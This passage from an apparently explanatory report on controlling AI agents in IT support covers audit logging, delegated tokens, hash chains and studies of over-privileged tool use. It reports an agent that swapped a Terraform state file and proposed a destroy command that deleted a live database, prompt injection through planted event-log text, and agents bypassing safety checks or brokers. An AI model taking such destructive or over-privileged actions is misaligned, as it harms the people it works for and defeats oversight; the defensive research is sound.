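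Keeper's three policies would probably help little here. The behaviour score has little to measure, because the model's traffic goes to the vendor's servers and not through the laptop. The administrator could manually mark the endpoint client as an AI agent, but then every command from the human technician would also wait for approval. The elevation policy might never take effect, because a program that already runs as SYSTEM doesn't need to request administrator rights.

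The company could still restrict what the endpoint client does, whether a technician or an AI agent is using it. For example, it could require approval before anyone deletes a VPN profile remotely. Requiring approval is reasonable for the few actions that are hard to undo, since technicians make mistakes too, but it would be too slow for every command.

A better solution has to come from the remote-support vendor, which knows which commands came from the model. The vendor could run those commands through a separate program under a separate account, and customers could then give that program narrower rights. TeamViewer already does part of this by running Tia's scripts through the Automation Client. A privilege manager could apply stricter rules to anything the Automation Client starts, if technicians don't use the client for their own scripts. TeamViewer doesn't say which Windows account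 Tia's scripts run under. If it is SYSTEM, the separate program makes the agent's actions easier to identify but doesn't reduce the agent's rights.

Buyers can check this in a few minutes by having the technician and then the agent run the same harmless command on a test laptop, and comparing the account and parent process that Windows records. If both match, no rule on the device can treat the agent differently from the technician.

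### How an agent deleted a course platform

In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the live system of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). It happened on his own laptop, not in a remote-support session, but the agent was working on production systems with rights much like an administrator's. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages.

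Grigorev decided to run the new site within the course platform's existing setup. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing the setup saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of what already existed and began creating everything again. He noticed the long list of resources, stopped the command, and asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates.

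While Claude was doing this, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two. Claude unpacked it and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed finishing with "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be cleaner than removing items one by one. Grigorev found that logical and let it run. The old file listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, network and servers. The automated backups disappeared too.

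Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake explains the duplicates, but the return of the missing file put the live system in danger.

Grigorev doesn't describe the credentials the agent used. The agent ran Amazon's command-line tool and Terraform from his laptop, so it presumably used the ones he had set up for himself.

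Removing administrator rights on the laptop would not have helped, since Terraform doesn't need them to delete things in the cloud. A privilege manager could have blocked the command "terraform destroy", and in this case that would probably have made him look again. But "terraform apply -destroy" does the same thing, and the agent could also delete items through Amazon's own tool, as he had asked it to, so the rule would have had to cover every way of deleting things.

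Requiring approval might also have failed. Grigorev is experienced with Terraform (he told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches it), yet he saw the proposal and didn't object. An approval request that contained only "run terraform destroy" would have given him no new information, but one that listed the live course database as the first item for deletion might have stopped him.

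The most reliable control would have been a separate credential for the agent, valid only for the new website. Amazon would then have refused to delete the course platform, regardless of which command the agent used or what Grigorev approved. Sharing one setup made that separation harder and saved only $10 a month. He has since turned on deletion protection for the database, though he notes that someone can still switch it off from the command line. An agent with his full credentials could do that, so he now reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

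## Audit records that name the agent: GitHub's log as a model

Grigorev knew that an AI agent had deleted his platform because he was working alongside it. An investigator with only Amazon's log might have concluded that Grigorev did it himself, since Claude Code was presumably using his credentials. hoop.dev's *An agent changed production. The audit log blamed a person* describes the same problem in a larger company. A row in a production database changes at two in the morning, and the audit log has one engineer's name beside every action of the past hour. The engineer is asleep, but an agent she started on Friday afternoon is still running and using her database login.

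hoop.dev sells a gateway for such connections and doesn't name the company, so the story may be invented. The mechanism is ordinary, though. The engineer and her agent shared a login, so their queries looked the same in the log, just as a technician's and an agent's commands do when both run under one Windows account. hoop.dev's remedy is a credential that belongs to the agent alone, which an administrator can revoke without locking out the engineer.

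A useful record has to name both the agent and the person who set it to work. A log entry under "agent-17" alone would identify only the program that changed the row.

### Impersonation and delegation

Agents often get access through OAuth, which lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing their password. An authorization server issues a token, usually signed data, which the program presents to the service. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that an MCP server using OAuth may authenticate only the person's consent, leaving the agent invisible to the organization's identity systems. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that addresses this weakness, but the weakness follows from how such tokens work.

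Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways for one party to act for another. Their document is an internet standard, also known as RFC 8693. Under impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only the technician, and the service receiving it can't tell them apart. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both. In the VPN repair, a token for deleting the stored profile might contain these fields:

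```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://broker.example.com",
  "sub": "maria.lind@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "vpn-repair-agent" },
  "scope": "vpn-profile:delete",
  "exp": 1791282000
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the technician, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent using her authority. The other fields give the server that issued the token, the access broker that should accept it, the one permitted action and the expiry time (10:20 UTC on 6 October 2026). Without the "act" field, this would be an impersonation token with the same rights. Its narrow scope and short lifetime would still limit the damage an agent could do, but the log would attribute the deletion to Maria Lind.

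To get a token that names both the technician and the agent, a program has to send the authorization server a separate token for each. Jones and colleagues point out that delegation is impossible with the technician's token alone, so an agent without its own credential can only impersonate the technician. Sending both tokens doesn't guarantee that the server will issue one naming both parties.

The technician's own token can also contain a "may_act" field, which names a party allowed to act for her. The server can then refuse a request from any other agent.

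The standard also covers agents that pass work to other agents. Suppose one agent reads the event log and then calls a second agent to delete the profile. The outer "act" field names the second agent, and an "act" field inside it names the first. An investigator can follow the whole chain, but under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow an action. The broker would therefore consider only the technician and the second agent before allowing or refusing the deletion, even if the first agent had just read text planted by an attacker.

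The "act" field doesn't indicate what kind of actor it names, either. In the standard's examples, the actor is an administrator in one token and a web service in another. Existing specifications have no consistent way to use the field and classify actors. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one, but it is an individual draft that expires on 1 November unless McGuinness renews it. For now, a log needs a separate field to show that the actor was an AI agent. The service also has to copy "act" into its log, because a token that names the agent doesn't help an investigator if the service records only "sub".

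### GitHub's four fields

GitHub is Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code, not a remote-access product, but it publishes the format of its agent log. TeamViewer doesn't publish the format of Tia's traces. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes four key fields.

| Field | What GitHub records | Equivalent in the VPN repair |
|---|---|---|
| `action` | What the agent did, such as creating a pull request (a proposed code change) | Deleted a VPN profile |
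| `actor_is_agent` | Always "true" for an agent's event | The technician didn't carry out the deletion herself |
| `agent_session_id` | The agent session that produced the event | This repair, as distinct from the agent's other work |
| `user` | The person who initiated the event | The technician |

With these fields, an investigator can find everything an agent did in one session and who started it. The hoop.dev engineer's name would still appear, but the record would also clearly show that an agent had acted. Remote-access vendors could add the same four fields to their logs fairly easily, because their software already identifies which commands came from the model.

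For some events, such as a change of billing plan, GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* also lists the access token's identifier and scopes, which would help an investigator work out what the actor was allowed to do. It lists a separate field for bots as well, so the format distinguishes AI agents from ordinary automated accounts.

None of the four key fields records an approval. The "user" field identifies whoever started the work, who may not have approved a particular change. The fields also leave out the agent's version, the result, and the state before and after the change. Omitting the before and after states matters less for code, because GitHub keeps earlier versions and can show which lines changed. A laptop keeps no such history of its VPN profiles, so a remote-access log has to record what changed.

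The key fields don't include the agent's instructions either. Cantina, a security vendor, says in its buyers' guide *Can your security platform show who the agent was acting on behalf* that GitHub's audit log leaves out prompts people send to the Copilot agent locally. According to Tenki, another vendor, code changes by GitHub's agent link to separate session logs, which supply some of the missing detail by listing the files the agent read and the tools it called.

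GitHub is also previewing a stream of full Copilot requests and responses for certain enterprise customers. It cuts off any that would exceed a 1 MB limit and marks them as truncated. The stream's published fields include the user and the time but not the agent session, so an investigator might have to work out which request led to which action.

Enterprise owners can filter the audit log for Copilot and look back 180 days, but an intrusion can easily go unnoticed for longer. Cantina reports that GitHub recommends streaming the log to another system to keep a longer history. A company would have to set this up before it needs the old entries.

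The filter also suggests that GitHub can label only the agents it recognizes. If another vendor's agent uploads code with an engineer's own token, GitHub would presumably record the engineer as the actor, much as the database did in hoop.dev's story. An event without the "actor_is_agent" field therefore doesn't prove that a person acted.

### What a recording can prove

A session recording can show what was on the screen. If the technician says the VPN client displayed "profile damaged" before anyone deleted anything, the video could confirm it, even though the log has no field for that message. If the product also records the technician's own screen, the video could show how much of the approval request was visible when she clicked.

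In a screen recording, a moving mouse pointer looks the same whether a technician or an agent controls it, and background commands may not appear at all. A structured record can attribute an action to the agent and include commands that never appeared on screen. However, it covers only what the software's designers chose to log, and its accuracy depends on the program that writes it.

Searching is much easier with structured records. One query could find every VPN profile that any agent deleted in September. The vendor Adaptive documents a log that administrators can search for text and filter by person, agent, time and event type. To find the same deletions in video, someone would have to watch the sessions or run software that reads text from the images. Keystroke captures are searchable, but they miss an agent's tool calls because those involve no key presses.

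hoop.dev's gateway produces something in between. It captures an agent's database session, decodes the traffic into readable commands, and lets an administrator filter them live or replay them afterwards. At present, the decoding works for only one type of database, PostgreSQL. Other database sessions appear as raw bytes, so the recording may be complete and still be of little use to the person investigating.

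Recordings also collect far more private material than an investigation usually needs. A video of the VPN repair might include an open email, a customer's file or a colleague's chat message, and a keystroke capture might include a password. The company then has to protect this material for as long as it keeps the recording. Structured records can be much smaller, but they may still contain sensitive data, such as a password in a command or the full contents of an event log the agent read.

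It makes sense to keep structured records of everything an agent does and use video selectively. For the profile deletion, recording from the approval request until the technician has tested the VPN would cover the most important few minutes.

### Fields for AI agents in OCSF and OpenTelemetry

Companies usually collect logs from many products in one place, and searching them is easier if every product uses the same field names. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) defines such names for security events. OpenTelemetry does the same for the data developers use to monitor and debug software. Both now have fields for AI, but neither covers everything an agent's audit record needs.

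OCSF version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a set of fields for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. A product can attach them to events including calls to other software, access to stored data, and activity by programs. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile* shows that the set consists of a description of the AI model and a "message context".

lmodel's *MessageContext* has fields for a session identifier, the application that made the request, the service that handled it and the AI's role, such as executing a tool. It has no field for an approver or the person responsible. lmodel is a third-party rendering of a development version of OCSF, so details may differ from the official release.

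OCSF also has an older object called "agent", which, according to lmodel, refers to installed software such as a backup program or a security sensor. A developer could easily put the AI agent's name there by mistake, which would make it look like one of those programs. Remote-support vendors create the same confusion when they call the endpoint client an agent.

*AOS tracing with OCSF*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, fits AI agents into the schema differently. It records the agent as a user whose type is "AI Agent". This type is numbered 99, OCSF's code for "other", because the schema has no category for AI agents. The agent's version and the details of its tool call go into a section for data that doesn't fit the schema. Another vendor might put the same details there under different names, so a search across both products could miss some of them.

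OWASP's examples include the agent, its session and its model, but not a human user. In an example about a customer database, the only reference to a person is in the agent's own explanation, "User requested customer information". If hoop.dev's engineer had used this format exactly as shown, the log would have identified her agent but not her.

OpenTelemetry describes agents better, with fields in *Gen AI* for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, and the details and result of each tool call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the version when it's available. These definitions are still marked "Development", so they may change, and the project has moved them to a separate repository.

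They also have no field that links an approval to an action. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that this is because they serve developers looking for faults, whereas an auditor needs to know who authorized the agent and within what limits. TinyFish adds that message contents aren't captured by default. This default is sensible for privacy, since OpenTelemetry warns that tool calls and their results may contain sensitive information, but an audit system has to capture at least the command.

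AWS says the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together. In the meantime, a remote-access vendor could use OCSF to describe the event and OpenTelemetry to describe the agent, but it would have to define its own approval fields.

### A record of the deleted VPN profile

Suppose restarting the service hasn't fixed the employee's VPN. The agent asks to delete the stored profile. This is hard to undo, so the company requires approval from a senior colleague rather than the technician. Once the colleague approves, the access broker runs the command and writes the record below. The OCSF names follow OWASP's examples, and "Proposed" marks fields that have no agreed name in the agent formats discussed above.

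| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-10-06, 10:14:07 UTC | OCSF `time` |
| Remote session | rs-48213 | OCSF `actor.session.uid` |
| Agent session | as-7710 | GitHub `agent_session_id`; OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Device | LAPTOP-0417 | OCSF `dst_endpoint.hostname` |
| Technician | maria.lind@example.com | Token `sub`; GitHub `user` |
| Agent | vpn-repair-agent | Token `act`; OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.agent.id` |
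| Actor is an AI agent | True | GitHub `actor_is_agent` |
| Agent version | 2.3.1 | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Action | vpn_profile.delete | GitHub `action` |
| Exact command | `Remove-Item -LiteralPath "C:\ProgramData\ExampleVPN\head-office.xml"` | OpenTelemetry `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| Approval | ap-3391, given at 10:12:40 for this exact command on this device | Proposed |
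| Approver | daniel.roth@example.com | Proposed |
| Result | Success | OCSF `status` |
| State before | File present, fingerprint 9c1e…; backup bk-0926 has the same fingerprint | Proposed |
| State after | File absent; VPN client reports no profile | Proposed |
| Recorded by | Access broker | OCSF `metadata.product` |

GitHub's fields are one company's format and not a standard, but copying them is better than inventing a fourth name for the same thing.

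The approval field has to refer to the exact command. One common failure in agent logs, according to Cantina, is that approvals are logged separately from the actions they authorized. If the approval record contained only "fix VPN", nobody could later tell whether Daniel Roth had agreed to a restart or a deletion. The broker can also compare the approved command with the one it is about to run and refuse to run it if they differ.

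The audit entry doesn't list the employee as the approver, although the employee may have clicked "Allow" to start the session. That click belongs in the record for remote session rs-48213, along with the time and the text of the prompt. Copying the click into the approval field would make it look as though the employee had agreed to the deletion.

Recording the agent's version helps investigators check whether an update caused a problem, such as several profiles disappearing the day after a release. A vendor can switch to a different language model without changing the agent's version number, so a full record should also include at least the model that generated the response. OpenTelemetry has fields for both that model and the one requested.

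"Success" means only that the command finished without an error. The state fields show what changed on the laptop, so a program other than the agent should check them. The record contains a fingerprint of the profile, a short value computed from the file's contents, because the profile itself holds sign-in settings that don't belong in a log. An investigator can use the fingerprint to check that the backup matches the deleted file, but only the backup can restore the VPN settings.

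### How a hash chain reveals changes

An intruder who deletes a VPN profile may also want to delete the record of the deletion. Audit logs therefore need tamper evidence, a way to detect later changes. A hash chain is a simple form of it.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same value, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find different data that produces a chosen value. The profile's fingerprint above is a value of this kind.

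In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash. If rₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ the previous hash and H the hash function, then hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁). Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones in this example.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read the event log | H(entry 1) | 5d2a |
| 2 | Agent restarted the VPN service | H(entry 2, 5d2a) | c81f |
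| 3 | Agent deleted the VPN profile | H(entry 3, c81f) | 07be |

If an intruder changes entry 2 to "Agent read the network settings", its recalculated hash will no longer be c81f. The intruder can replace c81f with the new value, but then the hash of entry 3 no longer matches. Removing entry 2 also causes a mismatch at entry 3.

However, the intruder could recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards almost instantly, making the chain consistent again. Someone would notice only if they had kept the original final hash, 07be, somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. They would also need that hash to notice if the intruder deleted entry 3, because the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. Even if the company copies the latest hash to a separate system every hour, an intruder can rewrite anything logged since the last copy undetected.

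The broker can't add the result of the deletion to an existing entry without breaking the hash chain, so it should write one entry before running the command and another afterwards, both with the same identifier. The first entry is also useful if the laptop crashes halfway through, because it shows that the broker was about to delete the profile.

Privacy rules can conflict with a log that nobody may change. A company might have to delete a command containing an employee's name while keeping the rest of the evidence. If it stores the command separately and puts only the command's hash in the chain, it can delete the command without breaking the chain. The software should add a long random value to the command before hashing it, and delete that value along with the command. Otherwise, someone could guess likely names and check which one matches the hash.

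The chain can reveal that someone altered an entry after the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was true. If a faulty broker records Maria Lind as the actor when the agent ran the command, the false entry still gets a valid hash. The chain also can't reveal an action that was never recorded. If the agent deletes the profile through a command shell that bypasses the broker, the broker writes no entry and the chain has no gap.

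A second, independent log helps with both problems. For example, Windows can record the programs that run on the laptop, and the company can send those records to a different system from the broker's. If the Windows log shows a deletion command at 10:14 and the broker's log has no matching entry, the agent or a person has bypassed the broker. The company needs both logs to establish this, and an intruder would have to falsify both.

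### Why the agent's reasons are weaker evidence

Some logs also include an agent's explanation of what it did. OWASP's examples contain a "reasoning" field. Adaptive labels such text "Thinking" and lets administrators filter it separately from actions and terminal activity. Keeping explanations separate from commands is a good idea because they are different kinds of evidence.

The broker runs the command, so it can record it directly. The language model generates the explanation like any other text, and the explanation is not guaranteed to match what led to the command. If someone planted a sentence in the event log claiming that the profile was damaged and needed deleting, the agent might write "Deleted the profile because it was damaged" without mentioning that the claim came from the log. An explanation requested afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the model can construct a plausible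 reason from the record of its actions.

The explanation can still contain claims that an investigator can check. If the agent said the profile was damaged, a technician can open the backup to see whether it was. The input the model received before it acted is usually more helpful, because it may contain the planted sentence. OpenTelemetry has an optional field for this input, and GitHub's preview stream would capture it for Copilot.

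A planted sentence found in the input may not have caused the deletion. To check, an investigator could run the same version of the agent on a test laptop several times with the sentence and several times without it. If the agent deletes the profile mostly when the sentence is there, the sentence is the likely cause. Repeated runs are necessary because a model can respond differently to the same input. The test also requires the company to have kept the full input. Because that input may include the employee's entire event log, access to it should be much tighter than access to the ordinary audit record.

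## Experiments on task-level permissions and human approval

An investigator can work out why an agent deleted an employee's VPN profile only after the profile is gone. The company would rather the agent had permission to delete profiles only when the repair called for it. Most of the products described so far grant permissions to a technician, a role or a device, because nobody has time to work out a separate set for every ticket. But an agent receives its task as text, so software could read that text and choose the permissions before the agent starts.

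### Choosing permissions from the task description

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a role ceiling, which lists every permission a department's agents may ever use. In the second, a small language model trained as a classifier predicts which permissions the task needs from its description. The third applies rules, drawn from the company's written policy, that forbid risky combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that can read a database loses the ability to make web requests unless its department needs both under the policy.

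Noyan used 600 tasks that a language model wrote for a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. Each task's label listed the fewest permissions needed to complete it. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counts for one to three risk points, and an agent with all 15 has 31 points.

| Checks in use | Average points removed per task | Share of the 31 points |
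|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% |

These shares are measured against an agent that holds all 15 permissions whatever its department, a setup few companies would choose on purpose. An agent limited by role is a fairer baseline, and against it the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining points. This still supports Noyan's main claim that roles are a very crude way to limit an agent.

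However, the score also rises when the system removes a permission that the task needed. With the role ceiling and classifier together, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one necessary permission. Noyan had committed in advance to a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a necessary permission and at least 90% of grants to be correct, averaged across the permissions. No classifier setting met both conditions.

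The agents mostly kept permissions that their tasks required. On average, an agent kept permissions worth 4.85 points, of which only 0.53 were for unnecessary permissions. A better classifier therefore couldn't make these agents much less powerful, though it could prevent many interruptions.

Noyan also gave the classifier's job to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six examples in its prompt. In the direct comparison, Haiku withheld something necessary in 11% of tasks, against 21% for the small model, but granted something unnecessary in 42%, against 23%. Noyan prefers the small model as a security gate, correctly noting that a wrong denial gives an attacker nothing to use, but someone still has to deal with the denial.

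The rules against combinations made no difference in the main test, because the classifier never granted a pair of permissions that the rules forbade. When Noyan switched the classifier off, the rules cut the risk points in three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. For example, one rule took web access away from agents that needed only the web, because every department's agents could also read uploaded files. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both of the forbidden permissions. Noyan concludes that such rules should take effect when an agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

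### Can an agent misuse a credential it never received?

Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever or deceptive it is. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an attack. In the VPN repair, an attacker could plant text in the event log instructing the agent to delete the profile, but the agent would read it only after the system had locked its permissions, so the deletion would fail. Noyan adds that the classifier doesn't have to keep up with the agent's abilities, because it classifies the user's request, not the agent's behaviour.

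Withholding a credential prevents an action only if the agent has no other way to perform it. If the endpoint client runs every command as SYSTEM, there is no separate credential to withhold until the vendor gives the agent narrower tools or its own account.

Withholding credentials also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the task description. Noyan's design trusts the classifier, but Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if someone had altered the description. All 600 tasks were legitimate requests, so the test didn't measure how often this would happen. Helpdesk tickets are easy to tamper with because employees paste error messages and forwarded emails into them. The role ceiling and the combination rules would still apply because they don't depend on the ticket, but a helpdesk's ceiling probably includes all five actions in the VPN repair.

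Even an honest ticket may not show which permissions a repair needs. An employee who writes "My VPN hasn't worked since this morning" doesn't know whether the agent will need to delete a profile. The classifier can permit the deletion in case it is needed, or permit only the diagnosis and make the agent ask again later. By then the agent has read the event log, and planted text may have influenced what it asks for. Noyan acknowledges that the design still has trouble with tasks whose scope grows over several steps. For repairs, it would be safer to use the ticket to set only read permissions and require a new decision for each change.

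Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that are too broad. The permission to read databases alone accounted for 34% of the risk points granted unnecessarily, because it covered both harmless and confidential tables. Splitting it up would probably help more than a better classifier. The "Read the event log" permission has the same defect.

### When agents choose a stronger tool than they need

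An agent with the right permissions can still make a poor choice. For example, an agent allowed to both restart the VPN service and reinstall the client may reinstall the client without trying a restart first. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use higher privileges than the task requires.

The experiment used 544 simulated scenarios, each with one task and six tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had wider powers than necessary. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It can use the personnel system's own update function or write directly to the database, which skips the system's checks. The first call to each tool without the extra powers failed with a temporary error, and the agent had five turns.

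Yang and colleagues counted a violation when an agent used a stronger tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Models seem to turn to stronger tools mostly after ordinary tool calls fail. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Tasks involving servers and cloud systems, which most resemble remote repairs, had some of the highest rates of stronger-tool use. Models were also much more likely to take administrator rights or bypass a safety check than to extend a change to more people or systems. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 42.4% for taking administrator rights, 45.7% for bypassing a safety check and 13.1% for extending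 a change. Restricting an agent to one laptop is therefore not enough if its tools let it bypass the laptop's safeguards.

General safety training didn't reliably stop models from using unnecessary power. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training to refuse harmful requests. Both became far better at refusing, but the rate at which they used unnecessary power fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense because the task is harmless and refusing it would be wrong. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%, but a helpdesk can't retrain the model inside a vendor's product.

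In the scenarios, every ordinary tool worked on its second call, so the agent never had a good reason to use a stronger one. On a real laptop, a restart may fail because the service is busy or because its files are damaged. Reinstalling the client would be excessive in the first case and correct in the second. The study measures how agents tend to react to errors, but can't show how often that reaction would be a mistake during a real repair.

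### Elastic least privilege: giving permissions a price

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that agents take the power of each tool into account when they plan. In their proposal, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and uses a limited budget to get more. The owner limits which permissions the agent can ever have. The agent sees how much of the budget each tool would use before choosing one. Extra permissions end when their time runs out, when the agent gives them back or when the budget is empty.

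Some combinations of permissions are always forbidden. In the paper's main example, one session can't combine text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. The session keeps its history, so an agent can't read private data, give up that permission and then publish what it read.

The price per minute is s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), with one term for each extra permission the agent holds. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The surcharge h starts at 1, rises with repeated requests and falls over time. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session has already collected. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the combination's three properties and 3 when it has two.

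In the VPN repair, the event log may contain both an outsider's text and the employee's personal data. Reading it would then involve two of the three properties and use 3 × 1 = 3 units a minute. Restarting the service would add the third property, because it changes something. The system forbids combining all three, so it would refuse this very common repair.

If software on the laptop removed the personal data first, reading the log would use 1.5 units a minute. Adding the restart would bring the figure to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units, ignoring surcharges, and the system would allow it. Parkinson and colleagues concede that their rule can obstruct legitimate work, and suggest that the owner approve exceptions or that a trusted step clean the data. A company could also decide that a local restart doesn't count as a change, but planted text could then trigger restarts.

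The paper's simulation uses invented settings, and the researchers call it an illustration, not an experimental result. A planted instruction tells a coding agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, one a minute, before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. A ban on combining private code access with publishing stops it from publishing anything. The owner then receives one request covering 22 more repositories, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts would.

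A budget limits how much extra power an agent can hold and for how long. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this doesn't limit the harm, since data can leak within seconds. They would therefore forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one. Their guarantees also assume that every route to a resource passes through the service that issues permissions, which is the same condition an MCP gateway depends on. An attacker could also deliberately waste the budget. The researchers class that as a loss of availability rather than a safety failure, though an employee might still be left waiting for the VPN.

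### Does the agent respond to the price?

Four researchers, three of whom wrote the proposal, have tested part of this idea. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. In some runs, they also instructed the agents to use the fewest permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. The labels gave the agents information but did not restrict which tools they could use.

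Labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool too early in 38.4% of scenarios without labels and 19.1% with them, but the share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73%. It often tried each ordinary tool once and then used the stronger one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Yang and colleagues' measure excludes these later cases, so it can make an agent look much more careful than it is.

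| Model | Used a stronger tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one | Finished without one, given labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

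The instruction made a large difference, probably because it told the agent to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, it worked at least slightly better without the labels. Claude's completion rate was low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The experiment counts this as an unfinished task, but on an employee's laptop it would be a good result, because the technician could take over with nothing damaged.

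As a control, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the cost labels with typical response times. This helped none of the eight models, and DeepSeek's rate of early use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. A vendor that adds even an unrelated field to its tool descriptions should therefore retest the agent.

The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about the original rates. It retested four of the six models that were above 30% in the first study, and two came out below 20%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 55.9% to 12.9%. The tool order and the way the models ran differed between the studies, and the researchers ran each condition in the later one only once. The tested models also aren't the latest, since the researchers drafted their labels with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The finding that six of 11 models were above 30% is good evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't predict the rate for a particular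 product.

### Harmless permissions in a harmful chain

All these methods check a single agent's task or session, so they can miss damage that two agents cause together while each stays within its permissions. Parisel (2026) proposes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that companies also look at which agents can influence each other. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads or if the two can exchange messages.

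In one of his constructed examples, an agent asks for a release and writes the evidence for it into a review queue. Another agent reads the queue and decides whether to allow the release. Each has the permissions its job requires, but the requesting agent controls what the deciding agent reads.

The same thing could happen at a helpdesk. A diagnosis agent reads an event log in which someone has planted the claim that the VPN profile is damaged, and copies the claim into the ticket. An approval agent reads the ticket and authorizes deleting the profile, and a repair agent deletes it. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would reveal nothing wrong.

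To find such connections, Parisel calculates the distance between the resources that two agents can reach as d = F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on their sensitivity. In his example, the smallest unit containing both finance and engineering is one level below the top, so D = 1 and the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Two resources within the same finance group are only about 0.01 apart. The company sets a distance threshold and examines the connections at or above it, checking among other things whether one agent can influence another that approves its access.

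This method would probably miss the chain on the laptop. The profile and the event log belong to the same machine, so the distance between them is too small to reach a threshold set to catch links between finance and engineering. Parisel leaves such local connections to ordinary least privilege. Elsewhere, the method could produce too many warnings, because he treats any message channel as influence in both directions. He offers the theory as a way to find arrangements that deserve review, but does not test it on a working system.

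The other proposals cover parts of the problem. Noyan's rules forbid certain pairs of permissions within one task. Elastic least privilege tracks what a session has read and applies the same history to its sub-agents, but it can't follow data that passes to an unrelated agent. Surapani and colleagues say the two main gaps in the field are limits on what permissions allow in combination and enforcement while the agent is running.

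### What a 93% approval rate means

When software can't decide safely, it asks a person. Parkinson and colleagues argue that narrow permissions shift the burden to users, who tend to approve whatever lets them carry on. They cite a figure Anthropic published in March 2026, which says that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic published it in an article about a safer way to skip such prompts, so it had an interest in showing that they achieve little.

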